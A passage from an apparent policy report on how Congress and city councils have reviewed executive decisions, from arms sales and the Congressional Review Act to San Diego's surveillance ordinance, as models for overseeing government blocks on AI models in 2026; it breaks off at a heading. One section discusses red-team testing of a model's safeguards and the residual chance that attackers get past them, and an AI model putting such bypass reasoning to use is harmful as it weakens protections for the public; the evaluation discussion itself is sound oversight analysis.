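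The president's veto is only part of the reason. Before the *Chadha* ruling in 1983, the two chambers could block a sale without his signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 172 resolutions under that older rule. Senators introduced about 60 of them on one day in September 1976, so the total is a poor measure of how many sales Congress seriously considered blocking. Committees released only three, and only one got a vote in both chambers. It concerned President Reagan's 1981 plan to sell AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The House voted against the sale by 301 to 111, but the Senate let it through by 52 to 48 after Reagan made written commitments about it.

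Congress changed the law in February 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, to block an arms sale. It came closest to blocking one that spring, when Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoons and a large number of Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stingers from the sale the same day. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

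The margins were much smaller in 2019. In May of that year, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency so that 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan could skip the waiting period. The Senate passed 22 resolutions against them in one day, and the House passed three of those. President Trump vetoed all three in July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes five days later.

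Secretaries of state from both parties have since used the same emergency power for sales to Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, to Israel in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and to three Arab states in March 2026. The law requires a detailed justification, but the Arms Control Association (2025) noted that Marco Rubio cited no specific emergency when he announced the 2025 sale to Israel.

The Senate voted on part of that sale, $295 million of bulldozers, on April 15, 2026, more than 13 months after Rubio approved it. Senators rejected the resolution to block it by 59 votes to 40, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026). The same day, they voted 63 to 36 against blocking a newer sale of 12,000 bombs, which Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) values at $151.8 million. Opposition to such sales is growing. Only 27 Democrats had voted to block sales to Israel in July 2025, according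 to Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel*. But 40 votes is still far short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

An AI law that let officials skip a waiting period in an emergency would need to define "emergency" narrowly. Otherwise, officials could routinely use the exception to clear models that Congress might object to.

### Agency rules

The Congressional Review Act looks much more successful. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 rules that Congress had overturned by October 1, 2026, more than half of them since January 2025.

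| Year | Rules overturned | President who signed | Administration that issued them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump | Obama, with one exception |
| 2018 | 1 | Trump | Obama |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | Trump |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden |
| 2026, to October 1 | 1 | Trump | Biden |

Nearly every time Congress has overturned a rule, a new president has wanted his predecessor's rule gone. The exception in 2017 was a rule that let bank customers join class-action lawsuits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it while Trump was president, but an Obama appointee whom Trump could not freely dismiss still ran the bureau.

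Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 repeal resolutions that presidents had vetoed by December 2025. Obama vetoed five, Trump one and Biden 11, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. Trump's veto, in 2020, preserved his own Education Department's rule on loan relief for defrauded students, which both chambers had voted to repeal. That is the nearest parallel to what would happen if Congress tried to reverse the present administration's decision about an AI model.

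The Act's deadlines also favour a new president. If an agency issues a rule late in a session, the next Congress gets a fresh period to consider it. For two decades the Act therefore seemed useful mainly against rules that an outgoing administration rushed out in its last months.

Republicans have recently used the Congressional Review Act against much older decisions. If an agency never sent a policy to Congress, the time limit for voting on it never started, so a later administration can send it over for Congress to cancel. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has done this with Biden-era decisions. In April 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 49 to take up a resolution against a ban on new mining in a Minnesota forest. The ban was more than three years old, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued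 Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had granted California three waivers that let it set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government. The EPA regarded each waiver as a decision on one state's request, which would put it outside the Congressional Review Act. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) recounts that GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on Senate procedure, agreed that the waivers were not rules. Congress disapproved all three anyway, and Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025.

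This weakens the assumption that the Act could never apply to a decision about one company's model. The June directive to Anthropic seems to fall outside the Act's definition of a rule, but a Senate majority can ignore the definition. Most courts that have considered the question read the Act as barring them from reviewing whether Congress or an agency followed it. A new administration could therefore send Congress its predecessor's decision to clear a model and call it a rule. It could probably withdraw the clearance on its own, but a disapproval resolution would also stop later administrations from issuing a substantially similar clearance without a new law.

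None of this helps a Congress that disagrees with the president in office. According to Brugger, Democrats had not passed any resolution against a rule from Trump's second term by February 2026. CNA reported after the November midterms that Democrats had won majorities, which should let them pass such resolutions from January 2027. But Trump can veto these, as Biden vetoed the Republicans' resolutions.

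### National emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president use special powers by declaring an emergency, which lapses after a year unless he renews it. Each chamber is supposed to consider every six months whether to end the emergency. For more than four decades neither chamber passed a resolution to end one, although some emergencies lasted for most of that time.

In 2019 Congress twice voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions. The House vote to override the first veto was 248 to 181, dozens of votes short of the required two-thirds.

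The only resolution to become law ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023. President Biden opposed it but signed it. His administration had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so a veto would have gained him very little.

Trump's emergency tariffs showed that Congress can also avoid a vote that the law is meant to guarantee. The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines in calendar days to force a vote in each chamber. In April 2025 the Senate voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. House leaders had already avoided a vote by passing a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days under the Act. The House voted against the Canadian tariffs in February 2026. Later that month the Supreme Court held that the statute Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs, which ended them without Congress needing a two-thirds majority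 to override a veto.

Even if Congress wrote a strict deadline into an AI statute, a House majority could suspend that deadline with one procedural vote. The tariff ruling also supports the argument that a company facing an unlawful order gains more from quick access to the courts than from a vote in Congress.

### Military base closures

A 1977 law made it so slow and difficult to close a large military base that the Pentagon closed hardly any for a decade. Most members of Congress accepted that the country had too many bases, but they didn't want to lose the ones in their own districts.

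In 1988 Congress found a way to let military bases close. An independent commission drew up a list of closures, which took effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution rejecting the entire list. Members could not remove individual bases. In later rounds the president also had to accept or reject the list as a whole before it reached Congress.

The Pentagon closed more than 350 military installations over five rounds, the last in 2005. Congress never rejected a list of proposed closures. In 2005 the House defeated a resolution of disapproval by 324 votes to 85. Members from the affected districts could vote against the closures and tell voters they had fought them, knowing that the closures would go ahead.

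The disapproval procedure for base closures did what Congress wanted, which was to protect a general policy from members' local interests, so the closures are not evidence that such a procedure is useless. But it is a poor template for anyone who wants Congress to correct bad decisions about AI. Someone who mainly wanted to stop members from rescuing a favoured company's unsafe model could learn from it, for instance by requiring Congress to accept or reject an expert panel's findings on several models together.

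The Pentagon has asked several times since 2005 for another round of base closures. A new round requires a new law, and Congress has refused to pass one, although it did not reject earlier lists when closures would go ahead unless it objected.

### The saccharin ban

In 1977 Congress overruled the FDA, which had proposed to ban saccharin, a popular artificial sweetener, from food. Canadian researchers had found bladder tumours in rats fed large doses of it. The agency had little choice, because a 1958 law known as the Delaney Clause barred it from permitting any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the risk to people.

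The FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, so the proposed saccharin ban would have left Americans without any low-calorie sweetener. Many dieters and people with diabetes complained to Congress, and the soft-drink industry campaigned against the ban. In November President Carter signed a law that, for 18 months, prohibited the FDA from banning saccharin. The law also required a warning label and called for more research. Congress repeatedly extended the prohibition. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000 after scientists concluded that saccharin caused the tumours through a process specific to rats.

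Congress turned out to be right about saccharin, though its members could not have known that in 1977. Congress was partly correcting its own earlier law, the Delaney Clause. Members had better reason to think that this law was too rigid, since it did not let the FDA weigh a small risk against a product's benefits.

The campaign had several advantages that an AI company might not. Millions of people already used saccharin, and they lived in every district. They could see what they would lose, while the possible harm was a small increase in a disease that takes years to appear. Congress also had time to legislate before the proposed ban took effect, and the president did not fight for the ban.

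A government order against a model already in wide use could produce similar pressure. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Commerce acted, so few customers depended on it. A model that officials blocked before launch would have no public users, so any pressure would come only from the company and some potential customers who had read about it.

### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state object if the president chose it for a national nuclear waste repository. The objection would stand unless Congress enacted a resolution approving the site within 90 days of continuous session. Congress has used this procedure once. In February 2002 President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in April the state's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected.

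The House overrode him in May by 306 votes to 117. The Senate's majority leader, Tom Daschle, opposed the site and would not have scheduled a vote. But the 1982 law let any senator ask the chamber to take up the resolution and prevented opponents from filibustering it. A Republican senator made that request in July, the Senate agreed by 60 to 39, and Bush signed the resolution two weeks later.

The guaranteed vote clearly mattered here, but so did the politics. Operators of power plants and other facilities in 39 states were storing radioactive waste and wanted it removed, while only one state was being asked to take it. The president had proposed the site, so Congress was helping him overcome that state's objection.

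Even then, the vote did not produce a repository. The project still needed a licence, years of funding and a willing administration. Harry Reid of Nevada later became Senate majority leader, and the Obama administration abandoned the site in 2010. No waste from those plants has gone there. A resolution overriding a developer's refusal to release a model would face much the same difficulty, since Congress would depend on other people to carry out the release, and they could delay or abandon it.

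### The TikTok law

In 2024, Congress avoided the problem of a reluctant official by making the decision itself, in a statute that named the video app TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance had sold it. The Senate passed the package containing the law by 79 votes to 18, and Biden signed it.

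A federal appeals court rejected TikTok's claim that the law was a bill of attainder, and on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the law did not violate the First Amendment. Congress can therefore restrict a named technology product, at least when it has evidence of a national-security risk and lets the company avoid the ban by changing its ownership.

Trump had tried to ban TikTok in his first term but later changed his mind. On his first day back in office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump issued four more orders delaying enforcement. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance completed a deal to transfer most of the American business, keeping just under 20%.

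The law had some effect at first, even without enforcement. TikTok briefly shut itself down in January 2025, and Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores for almost a month. The two companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could have totaled hundreds of billions of dollars. They restored the app after the attorney general assured them in writing that the government would not pursue them. Nobody else had a right to sue for the penalties.

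The TikTok case shows that Congress can bind companies by law but has trouble making a president penalize them. The law passed with large majorities and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, yet the sale came late and on terms the president negotiated. Members could have cut off funds or passed another law, but few who had voted for the ban seemed eager to defend it when about 170 million Americans used the app.

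A president could undermine a law against releasing a particular AI model in the same way, by promising the developer that nobody would enforce it. The developer would still take a risk, because the government usually has five years to seek civil penalties and the next president might do so. Congress could make the law harder to ignore by letting state attorneys general sue as well.

This weakness matters much less when Congress wants to lift a government block. Once a statute cancels the order, the company can offer its model again without waiting for the president to enforce anything. The president could still try to issue a new order under a different power, so the statute would have to rule that out.

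### Whether officials adjust in advance

A review power can influence decisions even if Congress never completes the procedure. Officials who expect a fight may change or drop a proposal, in which case no resolution is recorded. The low totals fit this explanation about as well as the view that the powers are weak.

Arms sales provide the best evidence of such adjustments. In February 1976 the Pentagon promised to give Congress confidential notice of proposed sales before the formal notice that the law requires. The State Department now tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about proposed sales 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. The chair or the senior opposition member of either committee can object by placing a "hold" on a sale. A 2020 report by the department's inspector general found that officials generally would not send the formal notice while a significant objection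 remained.

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that most of the useful oversight happens in the weeks before the formal review period. The formal period is too short for Congress to study a complicated sale, but committee staff can use the earlier weeks to get classified briefings and negotiate changes. The administration can then settle the dispute without embarrassing the buyer in public.

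Several sales changed under this sort of pressure:

- In 1975 the Ford administration withdrew a sale of Hawk air-defence missiles to Jordan and resubmitted it with assurances that Jordan would keep them at fixed sites.
- In 1985 Congress enacted a resolution on another sale to Jordan, which led Reagan to postpone it.
- In 2016 senators refused to bring a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan to the floor. But members also objected to the United States helping to pay for them, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer in time, and it expired.

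Counting only successful disapproval resolutions would make the Pakistani sale look like a defeat for Congress, although Pakistan never got those aircraft. It would also leave out Reagan's decision to drop the Stingers in 1986.

It is much harder to say how common this is. The early notices are confidential, so nobody outside government can count the sales that officials quietly changed or abandoned. The known examples involve unusually controversial weapons, and some sales would have collapsed anyway. Reagan made his concession after large majorities had voted against him, when he had reason to win over a few more senators before the override vote. His concession is therefore weak evidence that officials adjust when Congress merely has the right to vote.

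There is less sign of similar bargaining over agency rules, although agencies seem to adjust when they publish them. In April 2024 the Biden administration published an unusually large number of major rules, just before the period in which a new Congress might be able to cancel them. Officials may have worked faster because of the Act, but it is difficult to tell whether they also changed what the rules required. The GW Regulatory Studies Center now advises agencies to notify Congress of guidance as well as rules, so that Congress can't cancel the guidance years later.

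In 2025 the Trump administration ignored informal holds that members of Congress had placed on arms sales. In February it formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel despite a committee member's hold. It later ignored a hold by Representative Meeks on weapons for the United Arab Emirates, which the Stimson Center calls a serious blow to oversight. The members could enforce their holds only through a joint resolution, which Trump could veto.

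The holds had influence for decades, apparently because administrations chose to respect them. Administrations wanted the committees' cooperation on other matters and worried that Congress might take away powers they valued. Khawam points out that after Pompeo's emergency declaration in 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver. Congress did not abolish it, and later administrations kept using it.

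An AI statute could encourage the same kind of early negotiation by requiring Commerce to show committees its evidence before clearing a model. An administration that wanted Congress's help might agree to stronger safeguards or a smaller launch rather than risk a public vote. But supporters of an override mostly want protection against an administration that acts secretly and refuses to explain itself, and such an administration has the least reason to negotiate.

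A hold would also be of little use to a company in Anthropic's position. A committee uses a hold to persuade officials to delay an approval. Once Commerce has blocked a model, delay leaves the block in place, and the committee would have to persuade officials to reverse it.

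## What city councils did when police technology needed their approval

In many cities, local law forbids police to use a new surveillance tool until the city council approves it, whereas Congress can let most executive decisions stand without a vote. By January 2022, about 22 American cities and counties had such ordinances. They typically cover cameras, drones, licence-plate readers and software, some of which rely on AI. Councils have approved nearly everything the police asked for, often after changing the terms. In San Francisco and San Diego, they gave approval but later changed their minds.

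### From impact report to annual review

The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) sets out a typical procedure for a new tool:

1. The police draft a use policy, which sets binding rules on who may use the tool, for what purposes and how long they may keep the data. They present it at public meetings covering every council district where they plan to use the tool.
2. They write an impact report on the tool's cost, its risks to civil liberties, the alternatives and other cities' experience with it.
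3. A volunteer privacy board reviews both documents and advises the council. If the board takes no action within 90 days, the police can go ahead without its advice.
4. The council votes. To approve the tool, members must find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that the policy protects civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. They can rewrite the policy first.
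5. The police report each year on how they used the tool, and the council decides whether to keep, change or withdraw its permission.

Police can't use a new tool until the council votes to approve a policy for it. After that, the policy stays in force until the council changes it, so the annual review works like a disapproval procedure.

The ordinance lets police use an unapproved tool in an emergency, which it defines as danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage. They must immediately report the use to the council in writing and stop when the danger ends. EFF, a digital-rights group, wants emergency exemptions to be narrow. Congress gave secretaries of state much more discretion when it let them skip the waiting period for arms sales.

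California extended the idea to military equipment, including drones, ground robots, armoured vehicles and tear gas, with a 2021 law, AB 481. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) lists the law's requirements. Elected members must find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and they must decide every year whether to renew their approval. If the police have broken the rules for a type of equipment, members must refuse renewal or change the policy.

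### How often councils refused

Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, used public documents to check whether the laws had led to any oversight. She found activity in seven places and none in four, which tended to be smaller places. Two of the laws were too new to judge, and she couldn't verify what had happened in Nashville. Three of the seven active places had only produced reports so far, so her count shows which places had started using their laws but not whether their councils were willing to refuse the police.

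*Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet by supporters of these laws, reports that seven California jurisdictions had permanently rejected one proposal in total and had never ordered anyone to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County had policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about ten policies each, which suggests a total of roughly 190. The supporters wanted Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar law, so they had a reason to show that it would cause the police little trouble.

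The fact sheet also reports that councils sent several proposals back to staff and that public comment usually led to several amendments, but it doesn't give counts. An Oakland transport manager said the required questions had made his staff address issues they might have overlooked. The police chief in Davis said, "So far council has approved most of what we've asked for." He thought the real goal was disclosure, in which case a low refusal rate doesn't mean the process is failing.

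But disclosure works only if officials understand what they are disclosing. Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's 2017 ordinance in detail and surveyed five other cities in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*. They found notable cases in which government employees did not realise that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms or machine learning, so a council could approve an AI system without being told that it was one.

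Vendors can also withhold information through nondisclosure agreements, which they often demand from police departments. Only three of the 14 places in Fidler's study banned these agreements.

### San Francisco's armed robots

AB 481 led to the best-known of these votes. In 2022 San Francisco's police needed approval for equipment they already owned, including a dozen working ground robots. An early draft of their policy barred using robots for force against anyone. The police replaced that line with one allowing robots to be used for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and the danger outweighed any other option (Tech Newsday, *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots*; Axios, *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force*, 2022).

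The department had no plans to give the robots guns, but it wanted to be able to send one in with explosives. KQED reported that it had never done so. Officers would have operated the robots by remote control, so the city was not deciding whether an AI system could choose its own targets.

A committee had the policy on its agenda at six meetings between July and mid-November. On November 29 the 11-member Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, debated it for more than two hours. Supervisors added the conditions that officers first try the alternatives or conclude that they wouldn't work, and that one of three senior officers authorise the robot's use. The board then approved the policy 8 to 3.

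San Francisco ordinances need a second vote at a later meeting. In the week after the first vote, the decision attracted international attention, and three supervisors who had opposed it joined protesters outside City Hall. On December 6 the board voted 8 to 3 to replace the disputed passage with the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." It then passed the amended policy unanimously and gave it final approval a week later by 10 to 1.

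Five supervisors had switched sides, including Gordon Mar, who said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Some officials objected that nothing substantive had changed since the first vote (Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022)). They seem to have been right about the robots themselves, but the supervisors had since learned how strongly many people objected. The supervisors might have found this out earlier if the proposal had received more attention during its months in committee.

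The board also sent the question of lethal robots back to committee, so it could still have allowed them later. The board reversed itself easily because the police had not yet used the new power. Congress could use the same two-vote rule to clear an AI model, provided the developer had to wait for the second vote before publishing the weights.

### San Diego's backlog

San Diego passed its ordinance in August 2022, after residents learned that police had been using cameras in streetlights that the city had bought to save energy and study traffic. Departments had one year to get approval for the tools they already used or stop using them. By July 2023 they had identified hundreds of items, but none had reached the council. Some members feared that essential services would have to stop, so the council unanimously moved the deadline to September 2026. KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline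 for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023) reports that privacy advocates generally supported the extension.

The law's broad definition of surveillance technology was part of the problem. San Diego's list had more than 300 entries, including Google Maps and software for email newsletters. The city estimated that each review took about six months and required nine community meetings. Courthouse News reported that one volunteer on the privacy board spent up to 100 hours on reviews in some months.

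By January 2024, only San Diego's streetlight cameras and their plate readers had completed the whole approval process, which took eight months, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Signs Sweeping Changes to Surveillance Law*. KPBS reported that a handful of items had been approved. Mayor Todd Gloria blamed the breadth of the law, while some advocates blamed the city for not producing a definitive list and for leaving a seat on the board empty.

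Google Maps is decent evidence for the mayor's side. But one advocate suggested a faster review for tools with grant deadlines, which would have addressed one of the city's main complaints without exempting any tools from review.

The council instead voted 6 to 2 to exempt whole categories of technology. Advocates accepted that some items on the list weren't really surveillance tools, but they objected to the exemptions for police databases and fixed security cameras on city property (KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024)). The council did refuse the mayor's request to cut the board's review time from 90 days to 60.

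The exemption that matters most for AI, added in a late amendment, covers software that the police use to analyse data from tools that are already approved or exempt. The police could therefore connect a much more capable AI system to approved cameras without asking the council again. Vendors can also change a tool after it is approved. Abramsky (2026) points out in *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* that many contracts for plate readers and smart cameras let the company update the software without local permission.

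### The council changes its mind

San Diego's council has voted three times on whether the police could use the streetlight cameras and plate readers.

| Vote | Streetlight cameras | Plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, first approval | Approved, 7 to 2 | Approved, 6 to 3 |
| December 2025, annual review | Kept, 6 to 2 | Kept, 5 to 3 |
| November 2026, annual review | Withdrawn, 5 to 2 | Withdrawn unanimously |

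The privacy board advised against the programme before the first vote, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). Before the second vote, the board recommended ending the use of the plate readers.

At the December 2025 review, the council renewed 54 police policies, 52 of them unanimously, in one meeting of nearly six hours (KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025)). That averages less than seven minutes per policy. The two disputed programmes probably took up most of the time, so members can't have examined many of the others closely that evening.

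In June 2026 San Diego's city council left $2 million for license plate readers in the budget. Support then fell quickly. Two men sued in August, claiming the readers had led police to arrest them by mistake. Residents worried that immigration agents could use the data. KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) reported that federal and out-of-state agencies had been able to search the database for months the previous year. The police chief said the access had been a mistake and nobody had used the database for immigration cases.

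In November a Voice of San Diego reporter revealed that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim he was suspected of having a relationship with. The ordinance exempts technology the city uses to investigate its employees, but the woman was not an employee, and nobody suspected her of a crime.

Five of San Diego's nine council members could withdraw permission for the license plate readers, but overriding a mayoral veto would take six votes. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* reports that Raul Campillo, who had strongly supported the readers, became the sixth member to turn against them. The next day Mayor Gloria, who a month earlier had called restrictions on the readers a gift to criminals, promised not to use his veto.

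The police deny any misuse and say the cameras have helped solve 941 cases since 2023. At the meeting on November 16, one council member asked why the police hadn't told the council that they could track people who weren't suspects. The chief said he didn't know, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The annual review gave members a chance to act, but the information that changed the result came from a journalist.

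The council renewed permission for dozens of other tools that night. Its ban on plate readers applies to every supplier, so San Diego can't replace Flock Safety, the company behind its system, with another company, as Reno, Nevada, did after cancelling its Flock contract. But the cameras will stay on their poles until the city agrees on their removal.

KPBS counted twenty places that voted in 2025 to reject, disable or stop using Flock's technology. Some may not have had an ordinance like San Diego's, but the figure suggests that the single refusal in the 2022 fact sheet is no longer a good guide to how councils treat plate readers. Cities are still adopting these laws. Austin's council unanimously backed one in February 2026, although one member complained that colleagues unfamiliar with the 17-page policy had only three days to understand it (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST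 Act to create framework* (2026)).

### Police purchases and private releases

A city council decides what its own employees may use. If it says no, the vendor loses one customer but can still sell to other cities. If Congress voted to keep an AI model off the market, the developer could lose all its American customers, and it might challenge the vote on the grounds that it was a punishment.

The closest national equivalent is therefore the military's use of Claude rather than the public launch of Fable 5. Congress could require the Pentagon to submit a use policy for each type of AI system and vote on it. Members would then have to decide publicly about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two issues Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in their contract.

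A use policy also lets legislators permit some uses and forbid others. San Francisco police can still use robots to inspect bombs, for example. Congress could set similar limits on AI use by soldiers or federal agents, who have to follow orders. Enforcing such limits on millions of private customers would be much harder, especially if they could download the model.

Mayors in both cities can veto ordinances, so these councils did not have complete control. San Diego's council needs two-thirds to override a veto, as Congress does, but that takes only six votes in a single chamber. The mayor also can't use a veto to give the police a new tool that the council has refused to approve.

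San Diego's experience suggests that an approval procedure for AI would work better for new models than for ones already in wide use. When the city's deadline threatened to shut down everyday services, the council postponed it. Congress would probably do the same if its failure to act were about to cut off a model that hospitals and businesses relied on.

San Diego's ordinance requires further review of a contract for an approved tool only if the contract would expand the tool's capabilities. A similar rule would be a sensible way to decide which updates to an approved AI model need a new vote, but someone would have to test each update to find out whether it had made the model more capable.

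## Whether legislators can judge a model in time

Both disputes of June 2026 ended before Congress could have completed a 30-day review. If the review had started when each restriction began, Congress would have had until July 12 to decide about Fable 5, but Commerce lifted its controls on June 30, after 18 days. A review of GPT-5.6 would have run from June 26 to July 26, but the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8.

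Some members took longer than that just to ask detailed questions. Five Democratic senators sent their questions on August 3, 52 days after the directive to Anthropic, and asked for answers within 30 days. A reply on the 30th day would have arrived about nine weeks after Fable 5 came back.

A law could start the review earlier. Developers plan launches weeks ahead, and Executive Order 14409 lets them give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. If officials had to share their test results with a committee during that period, the committee's staff would already know the model when a dispute began. This would help most with planned launches. It would have helped less in June, because Commerce was reacting to a new finding by Amazon's researchers.

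### Short-lived models and long recesses

A slow decision can also go out of date. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, remained the most capable model or close to it for about a year. In 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and launched Mythos 5 nine weeks later, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 17 days after that. If Congress took three months to vote on a model, the developer might have replaced it by then.

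The delay matters more when Congress wants to lift a block on a model than when it wants to keep one in place. Customers gain little from regaining access to an older model if they can already buy a better one. A late vote to keep a dangerous model off the market can still be worthwhile, because a model that finds flaws in hospital software is still dangerous after a more capable one appears. But the vote achieves much less if competitors already offer the same ability.

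Recesses make the timing worse. The House was due to begin a seven-week break on September 17. Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reports that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson the day before to cancel the break and hold votes on AI safeguards, but he signalled that it would go ahead.

Suppose Commerce had notified Congress of a decision about a model on September 18. A 30-calendar-day review period would have ended on October 18, while House members were away. If the law counted only days in session, members could still have voted, but the review could have lasted into December or later. Under a report-and-wait rule, a harmless model might have stayed off the market for months because members were out campaigning.

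Drafters would also have to account for pro forma sessions, which the chambers usually hold every few days during a recess. These sessions last only minutes and few members attend, but they can count as days in session unless the law excludes them.

### The evidence a member would need

To judge the June directive, members would have needed to know what Fable 5 did in tests and whether other models could do the same. Because Anthropic and Commerce disagreed, members would have needed both sides' results. Developers have the fullest records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA could supply the government's results, and outside evaluators such as METR could describe theirs.

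The evaluators would also have to explain what their tests leave uncertain. Suppose they try 300 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. These figures apply only if attackers use the same methods as the testers, and they may not.

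Legislators would need to examine the safeguards separately from the model, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. They would have to learn which requests the safeguards block, how much legitimate work they also stop, and who tested them. The developer knows this best but will not want to give the details in public, where attackers could use them.

Some of the relevant facts are classified. Intelligence agencies may know that a hostile group is trying to get the model, or that the group already has a similar tool, in which case blocking the American model does less good. They may also know which government systems have flaws that the model could find.

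In August the senators were still trying to learn who had judged the risk. In their letter, reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) from Sen. Mark Warner's office, they asked about the roles of seven named agencies and offices and requested a classified annex if the answers needed one. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in testing. In a 2024 roadmap, the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had only encouraged the executive branch to share the results of AI studies in a timely way, which a review law would have to require.

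### Secret briefings and cleared staff

The rules on covert action offer one way to share secrets quickly. The president must normally tell the House and Senate intelligence committees about a covert operation. In extraordinary circumstances, he may limit this notice to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. They can object in private but cannot veto the operation.

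Briefing eight leaders would not be enough for a vote on an AI model, because the other members would be voting on evidence they hadn't seen. The leaders themselves might not understand the evidence. After a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme without consulting staff.

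Congress can arrange briefings for all its members when it wants to. The day before the House voted on the TikTok law in March 2024, national-security officials gave House members a classified briefing. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said afterwards that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok. In a single briefing on Fable 5, members could usefully have asked whether what they heard was unique to that model, but they would have had little means of checking the answer.

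Committee staff with security clearances are better placed to check, because they can read the underlying reports and question the testers over weeks or years. The intelligence committees already have such staff, but the majority party can limit how Congress uses them. In late November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said its regular briefings left it "uniquely positioned" to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how advanced chips ended up in China. In the same statement, collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), he accused the Republican chairman of excluding the committee from interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) cites Democratic sources who said their party had no part in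 the decision.

An AI statute could make such exclusions harder by requiring officials to give the evidence to senior members of both parties and their cleared staff at the same time.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from each chamber. The office had a budget of roughly $22 million a year when a new Republican majority closed it in 1995.

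The office could study secret programmes as well as public ones. In 1988 it warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield might fail catastrophically the first time it faced a real attack. Members were unlikely to get such a blunt warning from the officials running the programme.

But a full study often took more than a year. Critics complained about this, and it would be far too slow for a decision about one model. A new office could do most of the work in advance by choosing test methods, running them on existing models and recording which safeguards tend to fail. When a dispute began, its staff would only have to compare the disputed model with that record. In June, they might have been able to tell members within days whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the Amazon demonstration.

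GAO, Congress's audit agency, already has a science and technology team that could assess models for legislators. The team would need access to unreleased models, which developers have no general duty to provide. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Bowsher* would also limit GAO to giving advice.

### The argument over an AI committee

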